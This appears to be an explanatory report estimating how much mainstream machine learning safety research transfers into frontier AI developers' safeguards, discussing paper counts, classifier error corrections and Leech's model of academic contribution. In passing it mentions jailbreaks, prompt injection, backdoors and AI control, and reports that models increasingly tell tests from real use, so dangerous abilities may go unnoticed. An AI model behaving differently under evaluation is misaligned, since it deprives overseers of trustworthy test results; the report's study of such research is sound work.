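# Measuring How Much Mainstream Machine Learning Research Reduces Catastrophic Risk from AI

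## What it means for research to transfer

In machine learning, programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Universities and general AI conferences publish thousands of papers on it every year, and many concern safety in some sense, such as how to keep a model reliable when its inputs are unusual, how to tell what is happening inside it, or how to stop it doing damage while it learns. Mainstream machine learning research is the work published through these channels, whether or not it was meant to address catastrophic risk. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose models. Each of these frontier developers has its own training methods, tests, monitors and release rules for limiting severe harm, which together make up frontier safety practice. A research result transfers only if it changes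 that practice, however widely it is read or cited.

The open question is what fraction of the research transfers, and what fraction goes on to make a catastrophe less likely. Funders need the answer to choose between, say, a university grant programme and a team that builds safeguards alongside a developer, and researchers need it to choose a topic. The answer also determines how neglected catastrophic risk is. Thousands of people are already working on the problem if most robustness papers help, but only a small fraction of that number are if almost none do.

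More research may not be what is needed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev wrote with more than 100 contributors, is meant partly to guide research funding, but its contributors also hold that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents and that developers lack the incentives to use them.

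### The research fields

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes AI safety as a catch-all term without clear boundaries, and names robustness, interpretability and reward learning as highly relevant to it.

Robustness research deals with systems that work well in general but fail in certain circumstances. An adversarial example is an input designed to cause a failure, such as a stop sign with a few pieces of tape stuck on it so that a car's vision system reads it as a speed limit sign. The same system may fail in snow without any attacker if its training pictures all came from a warm country. For language models, the usual worry is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse.

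Interpretability researchers try to turn the millions or billions of numbers inside a model into something people can understand. A researcher might find that a pattern of internal activity appears whenever a language model processes a question about explosives. An engineer could then build an activation probe, a small classifier that detects the pattern and raises an alarm.

In reward learning, a system learns its objective from people instead of from a formula written by a programmer. A helpful answer is hard to define with a formula, but people can easily say which of two answers is better. A model trained on many of these comparisons can predict which answer people will prefer, and the developer then trains the main system to produce answers that this model scores highly.

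Safe reinforcement learning, which CSET does not treat as a separate area, trains agents by trial and error to collect a numerical reward while limiting what they may do along the way. For example, a warehouse robot earns reward for each parcel it moves, while its designers cap the number of collisions. The usual aim is to find the rule of behaviour π that maximises expected reward J_R(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d, where J_C is the expected cost (here, collisions) and d is the cap. Somebody has to define the cost, which is easy for collisions but hard for harms such as helping a stranger towards a weapon.

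### Frontier safety practice

Most of what outsiders know about frontier safety practice comes from policies that AI companies publish. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve companies described measures to prevent misuse of deployed models. Eleven covered protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft. Nine set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which stronger protection becomes necessary, and seven committed to tests that draw out a model's full abilities.

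The current policies are more specific. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. Its protections include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, access controls for trusted users, red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses) and payments to outsiders who report jailbreaks. For more advanced models, Anthropic also plans to use interpretability in systematic assessments of the model's behaviour and tendencies. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists options for a model that reaches a misuse threshold, including safety training, monitoring, jailbreak detection, account moderation and user verification. A governance body must then judge the remaining risk acceptable before external release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI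 risk* arranges its measures by stage. Sandboxes contain models during research, alignment tests and close monitoring apply once staff use a model internally, and protections against misuse and misalignment apply after release.

Machine learning papers could have supplied only some of this, since background checks and review boards don't require machine learning research. A fair test of what research has contributed therefore looks only at the technical ingredients, and the analyst has to decide how finely to divide them. Anthropic's (2026) web page on the policy's history still includes an October 2024 outline of four planned layers of defence: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring after the fact, and rapid response to new jailbreaks. The real-time layer alone involves a classifier for prompts, another for the model's answers, a way of updating the score while the answer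 is still appearing, and regular updates with newly discovered attacks. An analyst could count that layer as one ingredient or four.

The date also matters, because a fraction measured against the practice of 2024 may no longer hold. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) by August 2026, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

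### Five steps from paper to lower risk

Suppose a university group publishes a better activation probe. The paper could reduce catastrophic risk if an engineer at a frontier developer reads it, the developer's safety team trains its own version, the developer runs that version on customer traffic, and the probe keeps a would-be attacker from getting help with a pathogen. The paper's influence can stop at any of these steps.

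| Step | What happens | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Published | A research group releases a paper | The paper |
| 2. Read or cited | People at a developer learn of the result | Citations in company papers, but not reading or conversation |
| 3. Method adopted | The developer builds the method, or a descendant of it, into its training, tests or monitors | Occasional descriptions in company papers |
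| 4. Safeguard deployed | The method protects a model in use | Policies and system cards, usually in general terms |
| 5. Risk reduced | A catastrophe becomes less likely than it would have been | Nothing direct |

The loss between the second and fourth steps can be large even when the science is good. The *Singapore Consensus* describes the science of preventing AI-generated child abuse images as comparatively mature, and identifies the main constraints as standardisation, adoption and the difficulty of building safeguards that users cannot easily remove.

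Citations capture only part of the second step, because ideas that reach a company through conversation don't appear in citation databases. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an online essay that its author calls speculative in places, quotes a former OpenAI employee as saying that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally".

Adoption is even harder to observe. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models but redacts sensitive details, such as training methods. Current and former OpenAI employees disagree about how much of the company's safety research is published. Calvin French-Owen, who had worked there, wrote in 2025 that most of it is not. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said that most of its research relevant to existential risk is published, while Steven Adler, who had left the company, recalled pushback against publishing such work. They may disagree partly because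 they were describing different kinds of work. French-Owen was writing mainly about practical problems such as bioweapons, abuse and prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model), which are closest to deployed safeguards. If French-Owen is right, the unpublished research is the work that would show most about transfer. A commenter on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, an online analysis of company publications, objected that companies publish too little of their frontier-model work for published papers to show what share of it concerns safety.

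Deployment is better documented. Developers publish a system card with each major model to report its tests and safeguards, and their policies occasionally refer to relevant research. Google's list of misuse safeguards, for example, has a footnote citing a technical paper by Google DeepMind researchers. An investigator looking for university work would then have to follow that paper's references. Starting from academic papers is less promising. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a comparison of AI ethics and AI safety research, found that only 0.8% of safety papers from 2020 to 2025 use deployed systems as evidence. A method can transfer even if its inventors never studied a deployed system, but their paper will not record the transfer.

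The last step leaves no record because it concerns events that did not happen. Developers can test whether a safeguard blocks attacks or whether a model misbehaves, and *How we measure alignment* (OpenAI, 2026) argues that nobody can claim progress in alignment without measuring it. But test results are an uncertain guide. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

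Developers do not agree on what counts as a catastrophe. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes among its severe harms a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses. Anthropic means the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. A safeguard that prevents an attack that would kill 60 people reduces catastrophic risk under OpenAI's definition but might not under Anthropic's.

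No published study follows a body of research through all five steps. Existing studies each cover one or two steps, for different sets of papers and years.

### Forward transfer rate and backward dependence

Even with perfect records, "how much of the research matters" could mean either the share of a field's papers that are eventually used in frontier safety practice (the forward transfer rate) or the share of frontier safety practice that depends on the field's papers (backward dependence).

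In a hypothetical field of 10,000 papers, 25 papers supply 30 of the 40 technical ingredients in developers' deployed safeguards. The forward transfer rate, the share of papers that supply an ingredient, is 25 in 10,000, or 0.25%. Backward dependence, the share of ingredients that come from the papers, is 30 in 40, or 75%. A critic who says that hardly any academic safety work matters would be right, and so would a professor who says that the companies' safeguards depend on academic work.

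The gap follows largely from the sizes of the two sets. Let N be the number of papers, K the number of ingredients, F the forward rate and B the backward dependence. Say that each ingredient that rests on the field draws on b of its papers on average, and that each paper that transfers supports a ingredients on average. The number of links between papers and ingredients is the same from either side, so F × N × a = B × K × b, which gives

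F = B × (K/N) × (b/a).

In the example, K/N is 0.4% and b/a is 25/30, and the formula gives a forward rate of 0.25%. If the field doubles to 20,000 papers while the safeguards stay the same, the forward rate halves to 0.125%, even though the useful papers haven't changed and backward dependence is still 75%. A low forward rate in a fast-growing literature is therefore weak evidence that the field is useless.

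The factor b depends on how far back the analyst traces, so two analysts can get different forward rates from the same history. An analyst who credits only the immediate source of each method will find a few papers. If the analyst also credits earlier work and finds 20 separate papers behind each of the 30 ingredients, 600 papers count as transferring and the forward rate is 6%.

The forward rate can also be higher than backward dependence. If a specialised field has 50 papers and 10 of them supply 2 of the 40 ingredients, its forward rate is 20% and its backward dependence is 5%. The forward rate is more informative about whether a typical project in a field will be used. Backward dependence is more informative about how much current practice would be missing if the field had never existed, though it overstates the loss wherever company staff would have found the same method themselves.

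### The choice of unit

People count papers mainly because they are easy to count, but papers differ in effort, cost and consequence. Suppose the 25 useful papers in the example took four researcher-years each and the other 9,975 took one. The useful papers would then be 0.25% of the papers but about 1% of the labour. If they cost $1 million each and the rest cost $100,000 each, they would account for about 2.4% of the money.

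Value can be distributed even more unevenly. If a single safeguard accounts for 90% of the reduction in risk, and it rests on two papers, then 0.02% of the papers account for 90% of the value. Unlike a count of papers, value can also be negative. *On closed-door AI safety research* gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of reward learning. Its inventors intended it to align models with what people want, but it also made commercial chatbots possible, and the profits paid for more research on capabilities. Whether the method has lowered catastrophic risk on balance is still disputed, so anyone estimating its value has to judge whether its net effect was good or bad.

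The right unit for measuring research depends on who will use the measurement. A funder needs the risk reduction per dollar, specifically for the next grant, which may be far from the average for past grants. A researcher choosing a topic needs it per researcher-year. Judging how neglected a topic is also requires researcher-years, but only those of people working on it today. Papers are a poor proxy for this current effort because they appear months or years after the work and because company staff publish only part of what they do.

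## Counting the research

Estimating a forward transfer rate requires dividing by a number of papers, and published counts of AI safety research range from about 2,300 to about 56,000. Researchers made these counts by grouping papers by citation, training a classifier on hand-labelled examples, or having a language model read every abstract. None of the counts measures whether a paper bears on catastrophe, which requires a separate estimate.

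### Grouping papers by citation

Papers on the same problem tend to cite each other, so a computer can sort a large literature into clusters without any understanding of the contents. CSET built a map of science this way. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, searched it for robustness, interpretability and reward learning in four steps:

1. They took keywords from three overviews of the field, such as "adversarial example", "transparency" and "inverse reinforcement learning". They left out "distributional shift" because researchers use the phrase all over machine learning.
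2. They listed the clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained a keyword and at least half the papers were about AI. There were 42.
3. They read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster and dropped those mainly about something else, such as spelling correction or electronic health records. That left 13.
4. They read the titles and abstracts of a random sample from each remaining cluster, estimated what share was relevant (to within ten percentage points), and dropped clusters below 40%. That left eight clusters with 15,197 papers.

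| Area | Main subject of the cluster | Papers | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial examples | 4,406 | 96% |
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, data poisoning, backdoors | 967 | 82% |
| Robustness | Testing and verification | 781 | 79% |
| Interpretability | Making models, especially neural networks, easier to interpret | 3,521 | 86% |
| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
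| Reward learning | Robots learning from and working with people | 2,252 | 68% |
| Reward learning | Inverse reinforcement learning, human feedback | 1,352 | 81% (56% in the appendix) |
| Reward learning | People teaching robots | 435 | 62% (59% in the appendix) |

Multiplying each cluster's size by its relevance gives about 5,600 papers on robustness, 4,200 on interpretability and 2,900 on reward learning, or 12,700 in all. Using the appendix figures would lower the reward learning count to about 2,500.

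"Relevant" here only means that a paper belongs to the area, so a paper on fooling an image classifier by altering a few pixels counts in full. Reward learning was the most doubtful of the three areas. Toner and Acharya thought it fit awkwardly with AI safety because much of the work seemed to be about making robots more responsive to individual users. They were unsure about learning from demonstrations, in which a robot copies what a person does, and that topic makes up most of the largest reward-learning cluster. Safe reinforcement learning was not a category, and the only keyword related to it was "safe exploration".

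Sorting by cluster also loses papers. The five clusters dropped in the last step held only about 530 relevant papers, by the study's estimates. The second step excluded a cluster of 1,268 papers on the future of AI because fewer than half of them were AI papers. This omission is more awkward because the cluster is the one most openly concerned with catastrophic risk. It includes Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and the technical agenda "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

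The AI clusters on the map held more than 1.9 million papers, so the eight safety clusters made up about 0.8% of AI research. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which publishes the map, has since rebuilt it using the text of papers as well as their citations. ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science* warns that the new clusters do not correspond one-to-one to the old ones, so simply rerunning the count would not update that figure.

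### Training a classifier

ETO also counts safety articles individually. It defines AI safety research as work focused on making AI systems perform their intended functions in real-world conditions with minimal adverse side effects. The definition covers robustness, alignment with human values, explainability, unwanted bias, and testing systems in the settings where people use them. It leaves out most privacy research, and policy papers are less likely to qualify.

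ETO's *Documentation* of its article database describes how the staff turned this definition into a classifier. They labelled 2,806 articles by hand from titles and abstracts. They then wrote 83 rules of thumb, mostly keyword matches, which assigned rough labels to a larger set of articles, and trained a statistical model on those labels. As a check, other researchers independently labelled 256 of the articles using the same written definition and agreed with the original label 75% of the time.

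The results come in three releases, each covering a six-year window.

| Years | AI safety articles | Share with US authors | Articles with US authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | about 12,000 |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | about 13,500 |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21% | 11,829 |

The first row comes from ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* and the second from ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*. Both put safety at about 2% of AI research. The American counts in those two rows are the American share multiplied by the total. For 2019–2024, ETO lists the 11,829 American articles as 21% of the world's, which implies a total of about 56,000.

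The 2% figure is rough. ETO's *The state of global AI research* counted about 1.2 million AI articles for 2017–2022, and 30,000 safety articles would be 2.5% of that. For the most recent period, ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, or roughly 10% of AI research. That implies about 2 million AI articles, of which safety would be 2.8%.

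### The fall in the American share

At least part of the drop in the American share from 30% to 21% comes from a change in method. Faster growth in other countries would have lowered the American share without reducing the American count, but the count fell by about 1,700. It should have risen, because the later window replaced 2018 with 2024 and American output grew 66% between 2019 and 2024. If the count had held at 13,500, the share would have been about 24%.

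Between the two releases, ETO rebuilt the system that assigns authors to organisations and countries. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* says the corrections lowered some publication counts. ETO also stopped using Web of Science, a commercial database, and lost roughly 7% of its publications. A uniform 7% loss would remove about 950 American articles, not 1,700, and would not change the American share.

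Missing affiliations may have contributed too. *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex* (Jahn, 2025) examines a decline in author affiliations that users reported after a new version of OpenAlex, one of ETO's sources, came out in November 2025. An article without an affiliation still counts towards ETO's world total but may count for no country, which lowers every country's share. How much each cause contributed to the fall is unknown. The earlier drop, from 40% to 30%, is more likely to be real, because the American count rose over that period.

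### Having a language model read the abstracts

A 2026 count covers every paper accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the main general machine learning conferences. The language model DeepSeek V4 Flash classified each of the 55,794 papers, based on its title and abstract, into one of four classes: AI safety, truthfulness and explainability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety.

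| Conference year | Classed as safety | Safety share | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

Some of the rise may come from changes in how authors describe their work. A researcher who would have called a paper "robust text classification" in 2020 might present much the same work as a defence against jailbreaks in 2026. A classifier given only the abstract would count the second paper but probably not the first.

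Interpretability is the largest topic, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298), red-teaming (286), safeguards (199) and scalable oversight (164), the study of how to supervise models on tasks that people cannot easily check. These six topics account for 89% of the safety papers. Red-teaming, safeguards, monitoring (53) and tests for dangerous capabilities (55) are the closest to what developers describe in their policies, and together they make up about a quarter of the safety papers.

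Some topics tied closely to catastrophic risk barely appear. The model found nine papers on control, which asks how to use an AI system safely even if it is working against its operators. It found five on model organisms, models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study them, and three on biological risk. Much of the work on these topics appears in preprints, reports and blog posts, so the low numbers reflect where people publish more than how much work they do.

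The compilers also searched the full texts for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They found at least one in about 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers they could retrieve. The fellowship programme MATS was the lead organisation on the most papers, with 48, followed by the Montreal institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42, though the compilers credited Mila more generously than the companies. Among philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy was acknowledged most often, in 120 papers, compared with 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 for the Future of Life Institute.

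Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to a listed organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 (16%) in 2026. The compilers think they missed about a tenth of the affiliations, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure to only about 17%. Most of the growth has therefore come from researchers with no visible tie to the organisations that specialise in AI safety.

### Why 2% and 8.3% are compatible

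ETO's 2% and the conference count's 8.3% describe different years, different literatures and different definitions of safety.

The most important difference between the two figures is the years they cover. The 8.3% is for 2026 alone, while ETO's 2% is an average over 2018–2023. For 2019–2023, the conference count gives 215 safety papers out of 22,661, or 0.9%, which is lower than ETO's figure.

The conference count's share could be lower because it defines safety more narrowly. ETO includes explainability and bias, and the prominent safety clusters on its map covered algorithmic fairness and gender bias as well as data poisoning. The conference count puts much of that work in its other classes. The two counts also cover different literatures. ETO's total includes a huge amount of applied work by people with little reason to write about safety, such as the 10% of AI articles with a medical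 use. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS attract people who study the models themselves.

The gap is much wider in absolute numbers. For 2019–2024, ETO's figures imply about 56,000 safety articles, while the conference count includes 585. If 25 papers from those years ended up in frontier safety practice and both counts included all of them, the forward transfer rate would be 0.04% on ETO's count and 4.3% on the conference count. Since the choice of list can change the rate about a hundredfold, a forward rate means little unless readers know which papers were counted.

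### Correcting for classifier errors

Safety papers are rare, and a classifier that makes few mistakes can still get their number badly wrong. Two error rates determine by how much. Sensitivity is the share of real safety papers that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of other papers that it correctly leaves alone. The share it reports is then

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity),

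and solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Epidemiologists use the same correction to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

If the classifier used for the conference count had a specificity of 98% and a sensitivity of 80%, values assumed purely for illustration, the observed 4.2% would imply a true share of (0.042 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.022 / 0.78, or 2.8%. The classifier would have missed a fifth of the real safety papers and wrongly flagged about 1,100 others, nearly half of everything it flagged. The estimate depends heavily on specificity. With sensitivity still at 80%, the true share would be about 4% at a specificity of 99% and about 1.6% at 97%.

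The yearly figures suggest that a specificity of 98% is too pessimistic, at least for the early years. It would have produced about 54 false alarms among the 2,701 papers of 2019, but the model flagged only nine papers that year. From 2019 to 2022 the model flagged 114 of 16,042 papers, so its specificity over that period must have been above 99%. If specificity stayed at 99.3% and sensitivity was 80%, the true share for all years would be about 4.4%, slightly above the observed share. Specificity may have fallen since 2022, because recent conferences have many more papers on language models that are related to safety but not about it.

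ETO published error rates for its classifier. In testing, 73.1% of the articles it flagged were about safety, and it found 79.8% of the safety articles. If both rates held beyond the test set, the 45,000 articles flagged for 2018–2023 would correspond to 45,000 × 0.731 / 0.798, or about 41,000 safety articles. The two kinds of error nearly cancel in the total, but about 12,000 of the listed articles would not be about safety, which would make it harder to trace the listed papers into practice.

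The classifier's test-set rates cannot hold for all AI research. ETO picked many of the hand-labelled articles because they looked likely to be about safety. Its accuracy scores imply that about 31% of the test articles were about safety and that the classifier correctly rejected about 87% of the others (its specificity). A classifier that wrongly flags 13% of ordinary papers would flag at least 13% of all AI research, but ETO's flagged about 2%, so putting the test-set rates into the formula gives a negative share. The classifier must be much more specific on ordinary AI papers than on the borderline cases in the test set, but these scores don't show exactly how specific.

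To correct the count properly, people need to check random samples of both flagged and unflagged papers from the full collection. The unflagged sample has to be large, because if 1% of unflagged papers were really about safety, a sample of 300 would include only about three of them. Even a large sample would not settle the cases on which human labellers disagree.

### What the counts leave out

ETO counts only articles with an English title or abstract. The *Documentation* for its Research Almanac, the dashboard that carries these figures, attributes this limit to Chinese policies that have made Chinese-language data hard to get, and advises particular care with figures on China. Chinese authors' 12% share of safety articles is therefore probably too low. Toner and Acharya searched their map with Chinese translations of the keywords and found no new clusters, which is somewhat reassuring.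 But that was an informal check on an older version of the data, and ETO has since lost access to some Chinese sources.

ETO also warns that its data for the latest two years may be significantly incomplete, because publications take time to reach its sources. The conference count doesn't have this problem, but it leaves out workshop papers, preprints, and papers that were rejected or never submitted. The three conferences accept only 20% to 30% of submissions.

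All three methods miss work that companies keep private. This doesn't distort the count of papers under the definition of mainstream research used here, but it does affect backward dependence, because an investigator who sees only published work may credit a university paper with a safeguard that company staff had already developed.

All these gaps make the counts too small, but they could make the forward transfer rate too high or too low, depending on which papers are missing. Rejected conference papers probably transfer less often than accepted ones, so including them would lower the rate. Adding preprints on control or monitoring could raise it, because they may transfer more often.

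### More papers, lower transfer rate

AI tools are now also inflating paper counts by making papers much easier to write. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv, the largest preprint server, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions took eight years to double, then nearly doubled again in two. These figures cover every subject on the server. Submissions in its artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in the last two years, as Avasthi (2026) noted in a post criticising arXiv's response.

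That response was a cap of two papers a month per submitter, in force since October 1, 2026. Rejected papers count towards the limit. arXiv describes the cap as a stopgap while it improves its moderation. The cap applies only to the person who submits, and the blogger telescoper (2026) predicted that large collaborations would get around it by having different co-authors submit. Submissions rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

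Peer review does not necessarily prevent a surge in submissions from inflating the conference count. Acceptance rates at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS have stayed in the same range for years, so more submissions have meant more accepted papers. The three conferences accepted 8,905 papers in 2024 and 12,249 in 2025, and ICLR and ICML alone accepted nearly that many in 2026. Inflation cannot easily explain why safety's share of accepted papers doubled between 2024 and 2026, since authors in every field have the same tools. But it can explain part of the growth in the number of safety papers, which is the denominator of the forward transfer rate.

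Suppose five safety papers from each year's conferences eventually enter frontier safety practice. The forward rate would be 5 in 101, or 5%, for 2023 papers and 5 in 999, or 0.5%, for 2026 papers. Even if the number of adopted papers tripled to 15 in 2026, the rate would drop to 1.5%, and a funder looking only at the percentage would think the field was getting worse at producing useful work.

The age of the papers causes a second distortion. Three quarters of the 2,328 safety papers appeared in 2025 or 2026, and many of them have had little time to influence anything. Dividing the number of papers adopted so far by the number published so far will make any fast-growing field look ineffective. A fairer method is to follow one year's papers for a fixed period, such as three years, and compare them with another year's papers after the same period. This corrects for age but not for inflation,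 so the analyst should also report how many papers were adopted and, where the data exist, how many researcher-years went into the field.

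## Estimating the relevant share by multiplying guesses

One way to estimate a field's relevance share, the fraction of its work that bears on catastrophe, is to split it into factors, guess each one and multiply the guesses. Gavin Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, did this for researchers instead of papers. Leech was confident that academics contribute something notable but had little confidence in the particular numbers. The model is still useful because its assumptions are explicit, so critics could say which ones they rejected.

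### Leech's model

Leech questioned a common argument for working on AI safety, which is that hardly anyone else does. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, had estimated in 2017 that fewer than 100 people were working on it. Leech thought such figures left out academics whose research helps with AI safety though it has other aims, and he tried to set a lower bound on their contribution.

Several choices keep the estimate low. Leech counted only technical AI researchers in academic computer science, which leaves out companies and the social sciences. The model leaves out the value of academia's senior researchers, who can train others, and of its influence on policy and access to government money. Leech also put the university institutes best known for safety work into a separate "dedicated field", along with the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, some nonprofits and independent researchers.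 Perhaps a third of the dedicated field's work took place at universities, so the model's "academia" is narrower than mainstream machine learning research.

The definition of relevance is also narrow, since research counts only if it helps people control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people across most kinds of thinking. A classifier that stops a chatbot from helping someone develop a pathogen lowers catastrophic risk but does little to help people control AGI, so the estimate could leave out useful work on preventing misuse.

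The safety-relevant share of academic AI research, SR, is

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

where

- C is the share of AI work that goes into capabilities, or making systems more able;
- S is the share that goes into short-term safety, or making present systems safe;
- CS is the share of capabilities work that also helps with short-term safety;
- SL is the share of short-term safety work that also helps with long-term safety, which here means controlling AGI.

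The formula counts capabilities researchers because some of their work is also safety work. A vision system that noise can easily break is both a commercial failure and a hazard, so a researcher who fixes it for commercial reasons also makes it safer.

Leech multiplied SR by the number of academics working on AI, roughly estimated at 84,000 to 103,000, then applied an 80% discount because these academics are not aiming at AGI. The discount counts an hour of their relevant work as a fifth of an hour from someone who is aiming at AGI. Leech considered it harsh and chose it for the sake of argument.

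The following inputs are illustrative, not Leech's own. With C = 0.9, S = 0.05, CS = 0.1 and SL = 0.2,

SR = (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2) + (0.05 × 0.2) = 0.018 + 0.010 = 2.8%.

Out of 90,000 academics, that share is equivalent to 2,520 people doing relevant work, or 504 after the discount. Nearly two thirds of the 2,520 come from the capabilities side of the formula.

The dedicated field was much smaller. Leech found 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical safety research, since late 2018, and knew of 37 who worked on the subject full-time. A review of the field's 2019 output covered about 110 researchers. With these inputs and a dedicated field of 100 people, academia contributes about five times as much as the field does, even after the discount.

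### The least certain input

SL multiplies both parts of the formula, which can be rewritten as

SR = SL × (C × CS + S).

The estimate is therefore proportional to SL. Changing one input at a time, with the others as in the example, gives these results:

| Change | SR | People after the 80% discount |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 504 |
| 84,000 academics | 2.8% | 470 |
| 103,000 academics | 2.8% | 577 |
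| S = 0.02 | 2.2% | 396 |
| CS = 0.05 | 1.9% | 342 |
| SL = 0.02 | 0.28% | 50 |
| SL = 0.5 | 7% | 1,260 |

Better data could improve some of these inputs. Counting everyone who has published an AI paper would narrow the estimate of the field's size, and ETO's figure of about 2% for safety's share of AI research is a rough measure of S. SL is harder to estimate because it depends on what future AI systems will be like and what will go wrong with them. Leech needed only the weak claim that some work on current systems will carry over to AGI, but acknowledged that mainstream work would have close to zero relevance if short-term and long-term safety are separate problems.

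People disagreed about this in the debate over a later online post, *The role of academia in AI Safety*. One commenter expected AGI to be quite different from current machine learning systems, which would make work on aligning current systems of little use. The post's author answered that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was the only viable path to AGI that anyone had found. Frontier developers have kept building on neural networks since then, which weakens one reason for setting SL near zero, but this doesn't show that a 2020 paper on image classifiers helps anyone control a language model that can plan and use tools.

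A single value of SL also hides large differences between subfields. A commenter on Leech's post who had worked on AI for radiology believed that more than 90% of explainability research had very little value for understanding how models work, and so no relevance to existential safety. The commenter thought most of it aimed to increase users' trust and often amounted to showing them pretty pictures. If that figure also held for the roughly 4,200 interpretability papers on CSET's map, fewer than 420 would be relevant. Someone equally pessimistic about interpretability but optimistic about reward learning would need a separate SL for each.

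### Leech's list of examples

If the model is roughly right, mainstream research should already have produced many ideas that matter for AGI safety. Leech did a quick check and listed nine items, including:

- inverse reinforcement learning (2004–2016), which infers what someone wants from their behaviour;
- TAMER (2009), a method for training an agent from a person's feedback as it acts;
- active reward learning (2014), in which the system chooses what to ask people about;
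- adversarial training (2015), which trains a model on adversarial examples;
- empowerment (2005), a measure of how much control an agent has over its surroundings;
- AIXI (2000), a mathematical description of an ideal learning agent.

Leech also pointed to Stanford's Center for AI Safety, which worked on many of the same topics as the dedicated field without mentioning AGI or alignment.

The examples are good evidence that the academic contribution is above zero, which is all a lower bound strictly requires, but they are much weaker evidence of its size. The dedicated field produced about 50 paper-sized pieces of work in 2019 alone, and Leech thought two of them were more significant than anything on the academic list. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the model's claim about relative productivity did not fit with academia producing nine results in two decades when the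 dedicated field had produced two better ones in a single year.

Leech answered that the nine were just things a non-specialist had happened across, so there were probably many more. That is reasonable, but it applies to both lists. A proper comparison would need a sample of results from each field, judged by people who do not know which field each came from. Leech asked whether anyone knew of a review that weighed contributions to alignment by value, and thought a systematic study would be a big undertaking.

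### How large should the discount be?

Shlegeris gave Leech roughly a 30% chance of being about right on the relative contributions of the two fields, but thought a larger discount was more likely to be correct. Shlegeris argued that alignment probably needs focused attention, and that people trying to do something else will probably not help much with its core problems. Shlegeris suggested working backwards from the total value each field had produced, and estimated that the dedicated field does about 70% of the value-weighted work.

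If 100 dedicated people produce 70% of the value, academia's 30% is worth 100 × 0.3 / 0.7, or about 43 dedicated people. In the example above, 2,520 academics were doing relevant work. Since 43 / 2,520 is about 1.7%, the implied discount would be about 98%, and an academic's hour would be worth about a sixtieth of a dedicated researcher's hour instead of a fifth.

That 98% depends on the illustrative value of SL. If less academic work is relevant in the first place, a smaller discount is enough to reach the same total:

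| SL | Academics doing relevant work | Discount implied by a 70/30 split |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 252 | 83% |
| 0.05 | 630 | 93% |
| 0.2 | 2,520 | 98.3% |
| 0.5 | 6,300 | 99.3% |

With SL at 0.02, Shlegeris's 70/30 split is almost consistent with Leech's 80% discount. We can't tell from the split alone whether little academic work is relevant or plenty is relevant but inefficient. A funder would want to know which. If most academics are on the wrong topics, a grant programme can pay for work on better ones. But if they are on the right topics and make slow progress because they have a different goal, the funder needs to change how academics approach the problem.

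This method also risks penalising the same thing twice. Leech relied on the overlap inputs to capture the difference between people who are trying to solve the problem and people who aren't, and admitted that this might not be appropriate. A sceptic who lowers SL because academics have other goals, then raises the discount for the same reason, will get an estimate that is too low.

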